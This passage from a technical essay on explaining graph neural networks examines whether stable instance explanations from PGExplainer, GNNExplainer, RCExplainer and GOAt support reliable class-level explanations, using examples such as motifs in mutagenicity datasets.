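The assumption that every explanation is correct is also generous. *Factorized Explainer for Graph Neural Networks* (2023) calls an explainer *local* if its decision to include a node depends only on the node's surroundings within a fixed number of steps. PGExplainer is local. The paper argues that local explainers can't accurately produce the motifs in tasks with more than one, such as MUTAG with its nitro and amino groups. If a molecule has both groups far apart and a good explanation should contain only one of them, a local explainer can't coordinate the choice, because its decision about the nitro group doesn't depend on whether it has marked the amino group.

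GLGExplainer's results on Mutagenicity look rather like this case. Its clusters of instance explanations had an average purity of 1.00, meaning that each contained only one kind of subgraph, though this is less impressive because one of the two clusters was "other". Its agreement with the GNN also barely varied between seeds. Still, the rule "nitro group" matched only 81% of the GNN's predictions on test molecules, so consistent explanations did not produce a complete rule. Part of the remaining 19% may involve rings, because Azzolin and colleagues note that mutagenicity tends to be higher in compounds with at least three fused rings.

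### A ring in every explanation

An explainer that always marks the carbon ring is perfectly stable. If every molecule in the dataset has a carbon ring, that pattern covers 100% of both the mutagenic and the harmless class. A rule that predicts "mutagenic" whenever the ring is present would agree with the GNN only as often as the GNN predicts "mutagenic", which is half the time if the classes are equally large.

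Pooling doesn't help here. The chemist would get the same result from 10,000 explanations as from one, because they all contain the same error. The error only becomes visible when someone compares the classes. Lu, Mills and colleagues (2024), in *GOAt*, propose a measure for this called *discriminability*. They feed only the explanations to the GNN, average the resulting embeddings $h_S$ within each class, and take the distance between the averages:

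$$\Big\|\frac1{N_1}\sum_{i\in c_1}h_{S_i}-\frac1{N_2}\sum_{j\in c_2}h_{S_j}\Big\|$$

If every explanation is the same ring, the distance between the class averages is zero, which correctly shows that the explanations don't distinguish the classes. However, the distance can also be zero for good explanations when a class has two motifs. Suppose embeddings have one coordinate, and half the explanations in class 1 are at +1, half are at −1, and all those in class 2 are at 0. Each explanation identifies its class perfectly, but both averages are 0.

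GLGExplainer should fail visibly on the ring explanations, because its last network would receive the same input for every molecule, that a carbon ring is present, and so could make only one prediction. Azzolin and colleagues suggest that GLGExplainer's agreement with the GNN could therefore measure the quality of instance explanations, but leave this to future work.

Marking a ring isn't always wrong, though. GOAt's common explanations for mutagenic molecules consist of several connected carbon rings, and Lu and colleagues take this to mean that the GNN is more likely to classify a molecule as mutagenic if it has more rings. If so, a useful description of the class should mention the number of rings. An explainer that marks a single ring in every molecule would not show this, however stable it was.

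### Unstable explanations that add up

Unstable explanations can sometimes reveal the pattern. Suppose we have matched corresponding edges across 100 graphs of a class. In each graph, the explainer marks a given true edge (one the GNN uses) with probability 0.6 and a given false edge with probability 0.3, independently of the other graphs.

These explanations are poor. In a nine-edge molecule with three true edges, two runs would share about 1.6 of the 5.6 edges that appear in at least one of them, a Jaccard similarity of around 0.29, compared with 0.47 between seeds for GNNExplainer on Mutagenicity. In any one graph, the explainer marks a given true edge but not a given false one only $0.6\times0.7=42\%$ of the time.

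Across all 100 graphs, however, the true edge gets about 60 marks and the false edge about 30. The standard deviations are $\sqrt{100\times0.6\times0.4}\approx4.9$ and $\sqrt{100\times0.3\times0.7}\approx4.6$, so the chance that the false edge gets more marks than the true one is a few in a million.

This depends heavily on independence. If the explainer's decisions about the same edge in any two graphs have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the count is multiplied by $1+99\rho$:

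| Correlation | True edge | False edge | Chance of the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 ± 5 | 30 ± 5 | a few in a million |
| 0.2 | 60 ± 22 | 30 ± 21 | about 1 in 6 |

With a correlation of 0.2, adding graphs hardly helps, because the spread stays at about 20% of the number of graphs. More graphs average out random errors but not the errors the graphs share. The ring explainer is the extreme case, since it makes the same error every time.

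Explainers trained on many graphs are likely to make these shared errors. If an unlucky seed leads PGExplainer to score a certain kind of bond too highly, it will do so in every molecule where the bond's end nodes have similar vectors. GNNExplainer starts from new random weights for each graph, so more of its errors should be independent. Pooled explanations from GNNExplainer, the less stable of the two, might therefore give the better class-level pattern, though there is no direct evidence either way.

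Some instability disappears when we count patterns instead of edges. If GNNExplainer marks one of a molecule's two nitro groups in one run and the other in the next, the pattern count stays the same. If the equally good alternatives that Kosan and colleagues inferred are copies of one pattern, the instability is harmless at the class level, but if they are different patterns, pooling has to keep them separate.

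One could also remove redundant structure from each explanation before pooling. Cavalcante and Rocha (2026) argue in *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* that explanatory subgraphs may contain redundant structure specific to individual nodes, which makes the resulting rules less general. For each node, they compute a minimal set of node–feature pairs that is enough to preserve the predicted class. They then train decision trees on these sets and extract class rules from the trees. They work with simple graph convolution networks (SGCs) and report compact rules that closely match the network's predictions.

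Minimal explanations can miss a sufficient pattern. If every graph in a class contains both A and B and either is sufficient, the smallest explanation may always be A. A rule built from these explanations would then leave out B, and pooling them wouldn't fix the error because it is systematic.

The two-motif and ring cases show that stability isn't sufficient for a class-level explanation, and it isn't always necessary either. It still reduces the number of graphs needed when it comes from marking the right edges more reliably. If right edges are marked with probability 0.6 and wrong edges with probability 0.3, it takes about 20 graphs to put their expected counts two standard deviations apart, compared with two graphs when the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1.

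### A shared region without a shared subgraph

In RCExplainer, a region "covers" a graph if the graph's embedding is inside it. In a class-level explanation, a pattern covers a graph if the graph contains it. These can come apart completely. Give the two-motif class an embedding with two coordinates, $a$ for the presence of motif A and $b$ for the presence of motif B, and let the GNN predict the class when $a+b>0.5$:

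| Graphs | Embedding | $a+b-0.5$ | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 with motif A | (1, 0) | 0.5 | A |
| 40 with motif B | (0, 1) | 0.5 | B |
| Other class | (0, 0) | −0.5 | |

One boundary puts the entire class in one region, although no single motif appears in more than 60% of the graphs. Deleting A from any of the 60 graphs that contain it moves that graph to (0, 0), across the boundary, and deleting B does the same for the other 40. RCExplainer's explanations would therefore be correct if they marked A in some graphs and B in others.

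When each class has only one region, as with a linear classifier and two classes, two graphs share a region whenever they share a label, so the shared region adds no information. A region with several boundaries may not even determine the explanation of a single graph, because RCExplainer can mark different motifs in the same graph depending on the boundary, as in its three-class experiment.

Lu and colleagues provide some relevant measurements. They use the word "stability" for the share of graphs covered by the $k$ most common explanations:

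$$\text{stability}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{S\in\mathcal S_{\text{top-}k}}N_S$$

where $N_S$ is the number of graphs with explanation $S$. This is really coverage. Under this definition, it's trivially true that stable explanations hold for much of the class, but it doesn't follow that explanations which survive noise do.

In their comparison, RCExplainer's most common explanation covered at most 6.4% of the graphs in any class of BA-2Motifs, Mutagenicity or NCI1, the same datasets on which it had been the most robust to noise. Its individual explanations therefore appear to apply to very little of the class, even though the explainer is robust.

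The figure needs some caution because Lu and colleagues wrote their own version of RCExplainer after finding no public code, and because exact matching is very strict. Their explanations keep 30% of the edges, which is about 7.6 edges in a BA-2Motifs graph, but a house has only six. An explainer that marked the house every time would still have to add one or two edges from the random base, and different additions would count as different explanations. In an average Mutagenicity molecule, a nitro group and its bond to the ring would leave room for about six other edges.

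GOAt did much better on the house class under the same rules, with three explanations covering every graph. It explains each graph separately by writing the GNN's output as a sum of products and dividing each product equally among its variables. If a product is $10A_{11}A_{12}A_{23}$, for example, removing any one of the three edges makes it zero, so each edge gets a contribution of 10/3. GOAt has no random start, so repeated runs give the same answer. On the molecule datasets, though, none of its most common explanations covered more than 4.3% of a class. Uniform explanations in BA-2Motifs, where one motif determines the label, therefore don't show that explanations of real molecules will be uniform.

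### Pooling can produce the stability

Training on many graphs could make an explainer both more stable and better at finding class-level patterns. A small scoring network can't memorise the noise in every graph, so its explanations change less, and it also tends to mark structures that many graphs share. So even if stable explainers did give better class-level patterns, this wouldn't show that stability makes an explanation general. If we already know that an explainer was trained this way, its stability may be no further evidence about the class.

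Some methods make explanations more stable without using other graphs. For example, averaging the masks from ten GNNExplainer runs on one molecule would reduce the randomness. But the average still comes from one molecule, and if that molecule has motif A, the average contains no information about motif B. Fixing the random seed makes runs more consistent with even less computation, but improves nothing else. If stability made explanations more general, both changes should do so too, and there is no reason to expect that they would.

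### What would make the inference work

Four further conditions would be enough.

The explanation has to be faithful, which rules out the ring explainer. Building the explanation into the network doesn't ensure faithfulness, as *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* (2022) also points out.

Each class must also have few regions, with explanations from every one. A chemist who has explanations from only one of five regions knows nothing about the other four. RCExplainer already computes the number of regions and the number of graphs in each, so both numbers would be easy to report.

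The explanations within each region have to share a pattern, since two different molecules have no atoms in common. If the explanations fall into two groups, as in the example with motifs A and B, each group needs its own pattern.

These conditions can be combined into a rough guarantee. Let region $i$ contain a share $w_i$ of the class. Let $m_i$ be the share of its graphs whose explanation matches the region's pattern, and $f_i$ the share for which removing the explanation changes the prediction. The explanation both matches and passes the removal test in at least

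$$\sum_i w_i\,\max(0,\;m_i+f_i-1)$$

of the class. With two regions that hold 60% and 40% of the class, matches of 95% and 90%, and a removal rate of 90% in both, this gives $0.6\times0.85+0.4\times0.80=83\%$.

Finally, the patterns have to work on unseen graphs. RCExplainer uses training graphs to choose its regions from a sample of the boundaries, so a new graph can fall inside a region and still get a different prediction. If the patterns occur in all of 100 randomly chosen new members of the class, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of the class lack them, since $0.97^{100}\approx0.05$. The chemist would also need new graphs from the other classes to count false matches, and neither count would be much evidence about molecules from a different chemical family.

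Stability adds little to this argument. If all four conditions hold, the class-level explanation is well supported even if single explanations vary a bit, and stability can't replace a condition that doesn't hold.

### No direct test

No published study seems to change only the stability of instance explanations and measure the effect on the class-level explanation, although a limited search could have missed one.

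AIM comes closest to testing this, because Proszewska and Siddharth measured explanations of both single graphs and whole classes in the same networks. They found ProtGNN's instance explanations less robust than those of two graph kernel networks, GKNN and KerGNN, probably because ProtGNN samples subgraphs. The table shows how closely the learned patterns matched the accepted motifs, where 1 is a perfect match.

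| Network | BA-2Motifs | BAMultiShapes | MUTAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtGNN | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| GKNN | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| KerGNN | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.80 |

Class-level accuracy does not simply follow robustness. ProtGNN's explanations are the least robust, but its class-level accuracy is last only on MUTAG, and it clearly beats KerGNN on both artificial datasets. ProtGNN also did better than the kernel networks on sufficiency and necessity, so its less robust explanations were more faithful by those measures.

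This is weak evidence against a link, because the three networks differ in many other ways. They also learn their patterns during training instead of deriving them from instance explanations, so unstable instance explanations could not have damaged the patterns. The accuracy score compares each accepted motif with the closest learned pattern, so extra wrong patterns do not lower it.

Methods that do build on instance explanations would offer a better test. Liu and colleagues blamed instance explanations for GLGExplainer's failures but didn't try replacing those explanations. Lu and colleagues suggest that better instance explanations, such as GOAt's, could improve GLGExplainer and GCFExplainer, but they didn't test this. Even if GOAt's explanations did improve the results, it would be unclear whether stability was the cause, because they differ from PGExplainer's in fidelity as well as in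 stability.
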